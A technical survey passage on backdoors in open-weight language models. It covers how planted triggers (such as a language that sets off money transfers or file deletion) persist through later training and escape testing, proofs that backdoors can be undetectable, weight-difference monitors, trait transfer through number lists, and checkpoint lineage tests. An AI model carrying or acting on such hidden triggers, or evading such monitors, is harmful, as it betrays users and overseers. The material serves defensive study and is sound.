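*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) tested what later training does to a backdoor it doesn't target. The study used Qwen3 8B as an agent with tools for simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. Each model started with one backdoor, such as transferring money or deleting a file whenever the user wrote in a certain language. The researchers then trained the model on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and measured what happened to the first.

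This odd procedure is the first half of a proposed defence. Nobody can train away a backdoor they don't know about, but they can add a known one and then remove it, hoping that the unknown one goes too. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 runs. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | What the model does when it meets the original trigger | Cases |
|---|---|---|
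| Erased | Takes the original action less than 5% of the time and mostly no longer recognises the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Takes the original action at most 5% of the time but still recognises the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly surviving | Falls between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | Takes the original action at least half the time | 15 |

The models output a set phrase when they noticed a trigger, which made it possible to measure recognition separately. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, so "rerouted" overstates how often this happened.

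Whether the original backdoor survived didn't reliably depend on the kind of task or on whether the researchers used LoRA or full fine-tuning. The one clear pattern was that it never survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This pattern has limited practical use. Triggers of the same type shared a recognition phrase in these experiments, so the second backdoor probably overwrote something the first one relied on, and a fine-tuner wouldn't know which type to choose. In a small follow-up, survival depended on how the original backdoor had got into the model, which an outsider can't see either.

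The second half of the defence worked better. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original action occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, although relatively few of the 40 were persistent cases. One repaired model still showed internal signs of detecting the old trigger.

Training on a second backdoor is quite different from training on contracts or case notes, and the study used only one model and one test environment. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They found that clean SFT on programming tasks cut triggered behaviour in three coding models from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning barely changed it. Clean training therefore helps, but a fine-tuner can't assume that it has removed all of the hidden behaviour.

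### What testing can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts from some source. The chance that $n$ independently chosen prompts reveal no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test still allows, with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 10,000 random prompts, the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. More seriously, the bound holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

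If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion from the test source, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. But somebody who knows the trigger could put it in every document they send to the firm, and the model might misbehave every time. The test result would still be correct, but only for prompts from the test source. The backdoors that Huang and colleagues studied behaved roughly this way, producing the unwanted action in nearly every triggered test and almost never otherwise.

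Letting the model generate text freely doesn't help much in finding hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random samples from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

A cleverer search can do better than random sampling, but no search can find everything. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a customer who receives a model from a dishonest trainer. Their theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as loans to approve or refuse, and not about language models.

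If a customer can only run a model, a dishonest trainer can supply a version with a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will expose. This has been proved for any training method. The customer can't find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the honest one. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

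Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger theorem, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. For these networks, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice.

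The paper also proves that any neural network has an equivalent version that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change at all. In theory, then, fine-tuning can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. In practice, such a network would be useless as a parent model because the fine-tuner would quickly notice that training had no effect. The paper leaves open how far backdoors that are invisible in the weights can also survive further training.

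*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that later work has extended undetectability to pretrained image models and some deeper networks. These results all assume an adversary who constructs the weights directly. There is also an argument that a backdoor learned from poisoned training data must be recoverable from the weights. This offers some reassurance to a fine-tuner worried about poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, but less to one who distrusts the developer, since the developer controls the weights.

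Goldwasser and colleagues discuss verifying the training process instead of inspecting the finished model. A proof of the training process would have to cover even the random numbers used. It would also help only a customer who had specified the training method, which nobody who downloads a finished parent model has done.

### Comparing a model with its parent

None of this stops a defender from catching backdoors that are easier to detect. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start with the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent. For two matrices in each layer, they split this difference into separate directions:

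$$\Delta W=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{parent}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, $v_i$ is the matching direction in its input, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the connection between them. The method keeps the 20 strongest directions for each matrix, which makes 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. It then records how closely the model's internal activations line up with each direction during ordinary chats, and flags any input whose alignment with a direction falls outside the range seen so far. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, one of the directions should be nearly inactive in ordinary use and stand out when the trigger appears.

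Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with planted backdoors that unlocked harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the triggered conversations. They suspect this was because the trigger words also appeared in ordinary chats. A repeat with different trigger words went much better.

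The false-alarm rate falls as the system processes more chats. With $t$ directions and $n$ chats, it is at most about $2t/n$, so 1,280 directions would need about 256,000 chats to guarantee a rate of 1% or less. A firm could run this as a monitor on a deployed model. It would catch a backdoor when somebody used it, but wouldn't necessarily find one beforehand.

The method depends heavily on having the parent model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the finished weights without subtracting the parent's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, probably because a backdoor is a tiny part of everything the full weights contain. Subtracting the parent's weights removes most of what is unrelated to the backdoor.

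It also removes any backdoor that was already in the parent. Write $b$ for the weight change that created the backdoor and $\Delta$ for the fine-tuner's own domain training. Comparing the derivative with its parent gives

$$(\theta_{\text{clean}}+b+\Delta)-(\theta_{\text{clean}}+b)=\Delta$$

and $b$ has disappeared. Comparing Thomson-1.0-Small with Qwen3.6-35B, for instance, would reveal what Thomson Reuters changed but nothing that Alibaba had put there. To see $b$, the fine-tuner needs a trusted checkpoint from before the backdoor entered. The pretrained checkpoint would do if the developer released it and the backdoor came from instruction or preference tuning. If the backdoor dates from pretraining, the finished pretrained checkpoint contains it too. The fine-tuner also has to know which model really is the parent, which lineage tests can help to establish.

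Other methods that read the weights have similar needs. Khilar's method tries to identify words from the trigger without running the suspect model. It requires a trusted parent and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of that parent, which it uses to learn what ordinary training changes. Weight-based detection can also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

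Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the unwanted behaviour in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no alarms on 13 clean ones, all with at most 14 billion parameters. By the formula for random prompts, no false alarms on 13 models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee, but it is still worth running on a parent model because a hit would give the fine-tuner something specific to investigate.

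### Whether released models contain backdoors

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The results show that hidden behaviour can survive further training and go undetected in ordinary tests. They are not evidence that Qwen, Llama, Kimi or any other major release contains a backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan examined three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each instruct model with its pretrained version, ran a million chat transcripts through the instruct model, and looked at the chats that aligned most strongly with the directions that had changed. These chats pointed to training on mathematics, on prompts for the image generator Midjourney and, in Qwen's case, on emoji and Chinese political essays. They reported no backdoor, but they could have found one only if its trigger appeared in those million chats.

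Behaviour that depends on the input isn't necessarily a backdoor. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking answered political questions differently in Chinese and in English, but the difference could be an unintended result of the Chinese text in its training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fine-tuner can also bring in unwanted traits through training data that looks harmless. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In it, a "teacher" model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on the numbers. When asked for its favourite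 animal, it may now say "cat" much more often.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5 7B. Nief and colleagues, who used 10,000 number lists for each student, saw it for more animals in Qwen but not at all in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked in one of four models and failed for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

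The behaviour depended heavily on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' trials, student models trained and tested with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of their answers. When tested without a system prompt, the same students mentioned wolves in 13%, barely above the untrained model's 9%. Companies usually deploy a model with the prompt they used in training, so this dependence offers less protection than it might seem to.

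The effect does not require LoRA, although Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA was responsible because the effect vanished when they used full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a cat-loving teacher. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time and a rank-1 LoRA student 87%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The reported results use the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each set-up, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

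Penalties that kept the student near its starting point also strengthened the transfer of traits, which is a problem for fine-tuners, who often choose LoRA or such penalties to preserve the parent's behaviour. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that a slight preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit thousands of number lists than memorising them. They saw similar results when a biased model only selected preference pairs, so judge models might also pass on traits.

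Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can also transfer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. On 300 open-ended questions, a control student gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a student trained on 10,000 lists, 23.0% for 20,000 and 33.7% for 40,000. The students were about as likely as before to begin a refusal when given harmful requests, so a standard refusal test could have missed the change. A trial run on a small sample of the data could also have missed most of it.

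### Synthetic data from a sibling model

These results matter to a firm that fine-tunes a Qwen model on practice questions written by another Qwen model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. The riskiest teacher is therefore one that started from the same checkpoint as the student and then acquired different traits. An unmodified copy of that checkpoint has no traits that the student lacks, but its data could reinforce habits that domain training might otherwise have weakened.

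Models of different sizes don't share weights even when they share a name, but Dong and colleagues saw a similar trend from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version. Transfer between different families was weaker and noisier in most of their tests, so choosing a teacher from another family should reduce the risk but not remove it. Some transfer between families may come from faint clues in the text itself, which Feng and colleagues find consistent with their results. Careful filtering might catch those clues, but it can't catch a signal in number lists that contain no words.

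Backdoors seem to pass through generated text much less easily than general traits do. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), the teachers refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers or number lists refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%. Ordinary text contains little trace of a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, while the full probabilities contain much more information about the teacher. The students had at most 4 billion parameters. However, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors too.

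The teachers in these studies had deliberately exaggerated traits, and nobody has shown how much an ordinary sibling passes on through a normal set of legal or medical questions. A firm could measure this by having an unrelated model answer the same questions, training a second copy of the parent on those answers, and comparing the two fine-tuned models. Both should be trained on the full dataset and tested with the system prompt that customers will get, including on subjects that the training data never mentions.

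## Establishing which model a checkpoint descends from

Subtracting a parent's weights from a derivative's, as in the backdoor monitor above, works only if the fine-tuner has the right parent. A model's lineage is the chain of parents its weights descend from. For most public models, the only evidence of lineage is what the uploader chose to write down.

### What uploaders report

Hugging Face held about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). They cite a study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models had no documented parent.

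A Hugging Face repository can have a model card, a text file that describes the model and starts with a block of metadata. The "base_model" field in the metadata names the model's parent, or several parents if the uploader merged models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site displays the parent on the model's page and infers whether the model is a fine-tune, a LoRA adapter, a compressed copy or a merge, unless the uploader specifies this. The field is optional, and the site doesn't check it against the weights. "Base" is used loosely here, so the parent can be a pretrained or a preference-tuned checkpoint.

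Hugging Face staff sometimes help fill in missing parent tags. For example, davanstrien proposed one for another user's model in *Add base_model metadata*, and the owner accepted it. This makes the record more complete, but the evidence is still the owner's word.

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired people to annotate 2,875 of the most downloaded models, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked details such as which model another was derived from. They also describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Each repackaged copy adds a step to the line of descent, and if one copy has no tag naming its source, the models before it can't be traced through the metadata.

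### Reflection-70B

A tag can also be wrong. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B as a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis found it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

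Users then compared the weights. In *Weight diff visualization*, a Hugging Face discussion that refers to an earlier Reddit thread, yumemio wrote that the original upload was apparently based on the older Llama 3. Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload and that the files were a mix of several models. Another user compared the first ten layers of a later upload with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and that upload did look like a LoRA fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, as its model card stated.

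Both comparisons could be right, because they used different files, but neither could show which model had produced the published scores. A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, released weights, data and training scripts. Some users remained suspicious, and VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) quotes one who pointed out that Chaudhary could have trained a new model in the meantime to fit his account.

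Other models also inherited Reflection's declared parentage. The Hugging Face page for the model dream has an empty model card, but its family tree runs from Llama 3.1 70B through the Instruct version to Reflection. If somebody had built dream on the first Reflection upload, the tree would be wrong, and readers couldn't tell from the page.

Without weights to compare, outsiders have to rely on other clues, such as the model name in network traffic that revealed which model Composer 2 was built on.

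### From weights to a score

A visual comparison is enough when there are two candidates and the fine-tuning was light. A more general test requires choosing which parameters to compare, removing whatever all models have in common, calculating a similarity score and working out how high unrelated models score. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) do all of this without running either model.

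They start with a pair of matrices in each layer. $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the layer's input to a set of hidden units, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps those units back. Anyone who wants to disguise a copied model can shuffle the hidden units without changing a single answer. In tests on four well-known model families, shuffling removed more than 93% of the similarity that a direct comparison of weights had found. Thakur and Khoury therefore compare the product of the two matrices. If $P$ is the shuffle, then

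$$M=W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}=(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(PW_{\text{in}})$$

and the shuffle cancels.

These products have something in common even in unrelated models. Training tends to make them resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A test based on this pattern alone did slightly worse than guessing. The method removes it by subtracting the average diagonal entry:

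$$R=M-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the number of rows and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose two unrelated models have the products

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Treated as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. After the subtraction, each has a single 1 left, in different places, so the similarity is 0. The correction is much smaller in real models. Among independently trained GPT-2-style models, it lowered the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

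The lineage score is the average cosine similarity of these corrected products over all $n$ layers:

$$S(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\cos\!\big(R^A_\ell,\,R^B_{\pi(\ell)}\big)$$

An algorithm chooses the matching $\pi$ between the two models' layers, so reordering the layers doesn't hide a copy either.

A similarity score means little until someone has measured how high unrelated models score, and that baseline varies a great deal between methods. According to *FNF* (2026), CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal activations, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models.

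### From score to verdict

Thakur and Khoury took Llama 2 7B as the reference and scored ten public models with the same dimensions. Llama 2 Chat scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tune by another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The highest score among seven independently trained models was 0.0004. (The paper's text says all seven were below 0.00005, but its table lists one at 0.0004.)

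The rule is to call a model related if it scores higher than every unrelated model. CodeLlama's score of 0.336 is 840 times the highest score among the unrelated models, so it counts as related, which agrees with Meta's documentation. The score doesn't mean there is a 34% chance of shared ancestry.

The formal evidence is weaker than this margin suggests. If $k$ of $m$ unrelated models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

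$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

With seven unrelated models and none scoring as high, $p$ is 1/8, or 0.125. Even an exact copy of Llama 2 would get the same value. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 unrelated models with the same dimensions, and few model families have that many. The seven may not be fully independent, since they include two versions each of OpenLLaMA and Baichuan. The size of the gap is much more persuasive than the p-value, but converting it into an error rate requires assuming how the scores of unrelated models are distributed.

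An error here could lead to a false public accusation of copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it changes from layer to layer in the two models. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen, and the group's code and analysis went offline. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs of models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious compared with that range, but it is still only one statistic for one pair.

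Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. The tool combines that spread measure with three others, including a direct comparison of about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix. It identifies a parent only when its estimated probability is at least 0.90, and reports values between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive. In a test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives with documented parents. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90.

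Zero errors in 107 is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%, by the formula for clean tests given earlier, and the real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same models. Even a 1% rate could be harmful. If a developer scans 1,000 models, 10 of which are undeclared derivatives of its own, a tool that finds all 10 would also flag about 10 of the other 990, so about half of the resulting accusations would be false. A match is a good reason to check release records and run a second method, but it isn't enough to support an accusation by itself.

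### Which model came first

The lineage score for two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which one is the parent. Release dates often settle this, but they may not help with a family of dozens of repackaged checkpoints. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by adding a third checkpoint from the same family.

Suppose a parent model has weights (0, 0) and its two children have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to its children are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are closer together, with a cosine of 0.71. To tell which of two models is the parent, the method therefore computes this cosine from each of them, using a third relative, and picks the model with the lower value. In the real models, the cosine averaged 0.023 from the parent and 0.553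 from the child.

The method fails when one child has changed much less than the other, or when both have changed in similar ways. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the two children's changes and $\lambda$ is the size of the first child's change divided by the second's, it identifies the first child's parent correctly only when

$$\rho<\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Comparing a very light fine-tune against a heavily trained relative can therefore get the direction of descent backwards. Averaging over several relatives made such errors rarer. The study took its reference labels from Hugging Face's metadata, so some of them may be wrong.

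Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer direction without any access to the weights. They need only the probability that each model assigns to given answers, which some online services report. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training data more probable, and later fine-tunes largely inherit that gain. For each candidate parent, the method, called TRACE-Edge, measures the suspect's gain $\delta$ on every task and computes

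$$s=\delta_{(1)}-\max\big(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest gains and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest, which may be negative. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then on translation. Compared with the mathematics model, the final one gains 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere, so $s=0.5$. Compared with the original, it gains 0.6 on mathematics and 0.5 on translation, so $s=0.1$. TRACE-Edge correctly favours the mathematics model as the parent.

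The table compares the four methods on their own test sets, so the results can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | What it determines | Test set | Result | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Which known model is the ancestor | 13 derivatives, 107 unrelated pairs | 13 of 13 parents found, no false positives | Added layers, some compressed formats |
| Thakur and Khoury | Whether two models share ancestry | 3 derivatives and 7 unrelated models | No errors | Different depth or width |
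| Li and colleagues | Which of two relatives is the parent | 176 models in 16 families | 95.3% correct with one extra relative | No third relative, very light fine-tuning |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Each model's parent, without weights | 25 purpose-built family trees | 74.0% correct with the training examples, 55.8% without | Unknown tasks, missing family members |

TRACE-Edge needs the least access of the four, but its accuracy varied widely between kinds of tree. On 25 family trees built on Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy without the training examples was 23%, below the 33% from guessing that every model descends directly from the original. On the same trees, measuring the distance between weights found every parent–child link but not which model was the parent.

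The weight-based methods can also miss a model's real ancestry. SOLAR-10.7B descends from Mistral 7B, but its developers expanded it from 32 layers to 48, and modelDNA reported no match. A copier could also train a model to lower its lineage score. When Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network, they lowered the score to the level of an unrelated model and increased the network's error by only 1.5%. They didn't try it on a language model.

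### Pretrained parent or tuned sibling

A fine-tuner often needs to know whether a model started from the pretrained or the preference-tuned checkpoint of a known family. Overall weight similarity hardly helps, because a derivative of either checkpoint will resemble both. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared the pretrained and instruct versions of several Qwen and Llama models using four kinds of weight fingerprint, and every similarity score was between 0.997 and 1.000.

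The error rates above mostly don't cover this question. Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the right family out of their 107 pairs, because such models do share ancestry. In the closest published result, Li and colleagues distinguished parent–child pairs from siblings with 82.4% balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of pair equal weight. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), classifiers that used only models' answers told some close relatives apart easily but did only modestly better than chance on others.

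With both of the developer's checkpoints, a more direct calculation is possible. Let $T=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$ again be the change made by the developer's tuning, and compute how much of it is present in the suspect:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\langle\theta_{\text{suspect}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\,T\rangle}{\lVert T\rVert^2}$$

If the fine-tuner's own changes are unrelated to $T$, $\hat\mu$ is close to 1 for a model that started from the tuned checkpoint and close to 0 for one that started from the pretrained checkpoint. In the earlier two-weight example, the pretrained checkpoint was (1.0, 2.0) and $T$ was (0.3, −0.1). If domain training adds (0.1, 0.3), starting from the tuned checkpoint gives (1.4, 2.2) and $\hat\mu=1$, while starting from the pretrained one gives (1.1, 2.3) and $\hat\mu=0$.

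Bin Adil and Aamir use a similar calculation to work out how much each parent contributed to a merged model. They tested it on AlphaMonarch-7B, with the model's true parent and two decoys as candidates, and it assigned a weight of 1.000 to the parent and about zero to the decoys. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case and the candidates were all fine-tunes of Mistral. The list of candidates also has to be complete. When they left out the true parent, the calculation gave a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

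Intermediate values of $\hat\mu$ are harder to interpret. The Tajik model that its developers blended with 20% of Google's tuned Gemma should score about 0.2. But a model could also score above 0 without using the tuned checkpoint, if its fine-tuner ran their own instruction tuning on data like the original developer's. A graft scores about 1 even though its domain training took place on the pretrained checkpoint, so both checkpoints are its ancestors.

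This calculation could probably show which checkpoint Aegis-SFT-DPO, the derivative whose safety scores resembled those of the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, descends from, since Meta released both checkpoints. It can't be done for derivatives of Qwen3 32B, because Alibaba hasn't released the pretrained checkpoint to subtract. But an outsider couldn't have started from that checkpoint either, unless Alibaba had supplied it privately.

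### What lineage leaves out

A model's provenance, the full record of its origin, includes its lineage, data, preference labels, reward signals and training steps. Proof that model B descends from model A shows that A's training influenced B's weights, but it doesn't reveal A's preference data, its reward model or the instructions its developer gave to raters.

Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996 against the same parent, although different groups had tuned them on different data. Examining the weight differences more closely would distinguish the two models, but it couldn't recover everything about their training. Suppose one developer tells raters to prefer cautious medical answers, and another gives no such instruction but happens to hire cautious raters. If the raters choose the same answers and the rest of the training is identical, the two models will have identical weights,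 and no test of those weights could show which developer gave the instruction. Records, including some kinds of proof of training, could show this, but the developer has to keep them during training.

One model can also influence another without sharing weights, as in distillation. Thakur and Khoury trained small students from fresh weights to imitate a teacher. The students' average lineage score was 0.002, compared with 0.003 for models unrelated to the teacher. The students imitated the teacher only slightly better than an independently trained model did, but closer imitation wouldn't make their weights descend from the teacher's.

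A lineage test on Olmo 3 should therefore correctly find no descent from Qwen, even though Qwen models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers in its preference tuning. A test on Tenet's weights could confirm that it descends from Kimi K3, but it wouldn't reveal that Kimi 2.6 had graded Tenet's work.

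## What developers publish about their preference tuning

A fine-tuner can't tell from the weights what a developer told its raters or which answers it rewarded, and so depends on what the developer publishes. The table compares OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. "Not found" means that no public copy or description was found, though one may exist.

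| Item | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | No | Yes for 9B and 35B, unclear for 397B | Not found | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Not found | Not found | Not found | Yes |
| SFT data | Topics only | Not found | Not found | Yes |
| Preference pairs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Yes |
| Reward or judge models | Not found | Not found | Not found | Qwen3 32B, for open-ended chat |
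| Rater instructions | Not found | Not found | Not found | No raters for the Think model's pairs |
| Written rules of behaviour | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Safety tests | Yes, in detail | Not found | Cyberattack tests | Yes |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Apache 2.0 (397B) | Kimi K3 License | Apache 2.0 |

Even the "yes" for Qwen3.5's pretrained checkpoints needs qualifying. Qwen describes the 35-billion-parameter version as "pre-trained only" on its model card, but adds that it trained the markers that open and close chat messages so that people could use LoRA with the official chat template. The card for the 9-billion-parameter version is less clear, because Qwen lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". A user who wanted a clean starting point asked on Hugging Face whether that checkpoint had been through any instruction, preference or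 safety training, but nobody had replied by July 2026.

If Alibaba did some of its tuning before it saved the "Base" checkpoint, subtracting that checkpoint's weights from the tuned ones would not capture that tuning. Qwen labels the released weights of its largest model, which Thomson Reuters started from, "post-trained".

Moonshot shared more of its engineering. Along with K3's weights, it released attention code, a communication library and tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The third-party notes on K3 list six such repositories under permissive licences, including the sandbox system behind its reinforcement learning on agent tasks. They also describe how Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning and distilled them into one. Moonshot AI's model card offers only one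 set of weights, so a fine-tuner cannot compare the specialists to see what each kind of training contributed. The weights have stricter licence terms than the tools, since large businesses that host models for others need a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026).

These developers are most forthcoming about how to format a conversation, since the model works badly if users get it wrong. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss to remove the reasoning from earlier turns, while Moonshot tells users of K3 to pass it back unchanged. Anyone who fine-tuned both models on the same dataset would therefore be using the wrong format for one of them.

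### What OpenAI published about gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the tuning of both models in a few paragraphs. OpenAI used reinforcement learning similar to that used for its closed model o3, on "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more". According to the card, this training gave the models a personality similar to ChatGPT's. A firm that fine-tunes gpt-oss therefore inherits much of that personality without knowing who or what scored the answers used in training.

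The outline is still useful in places. OpenAI tuned gpt-oss to follow its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. If gpt-oss refuses a request that the Model Spec allows, the refusal is more likely a side effect of training than a rule the fine-tuner should respect. But the Model Spec doesn't show how training balanced its rules when they conflicted, or how many examples covered each one.

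OpenAI also did not directly supervise the models' written reasoning, because it believes the reasoning is more useful for detecting misbehaviour if it hasn't been trained to look good. A fine-tuner can't verify this from the weights, but can easily undo it, because SFT on worked reasoning in law or medicine supervises the reasoning directly.

Some of the statements are too brief to evaluate. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, although other groups have had success with it. They say comparisons are hard because model cards often omit details such as how much data the filters removed.

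The safety tests are the best-documented part. OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the 120-billion-parameter model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the model card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it didn't. The tests are good evidence about deliberate misuse with the techniques of the time, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many refusals would survive ordinary training on clinical notes.

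### Jack Morris's attempt to reverse the tuning

OpenAI released no pretrained checkpoint for gpt-oss. The "base model weights" link in the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry leads to the tuned model, because the index repeats the same entry where the distinction between base and tuned weights can't be applied. Within two weeks of the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried to make a substitute for the pretrained checkpoint from the 20-billion-parameter model.

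According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small low-rank change might be enough to bring back the old behaviour. After prompting failed, Morris trained a rank-16 LoRA addition on three of the model's 24 layers, using about 20,000 ordinary web documents. The addition has about 0.3% as many parameters as the model, and training took four days on eight processors.

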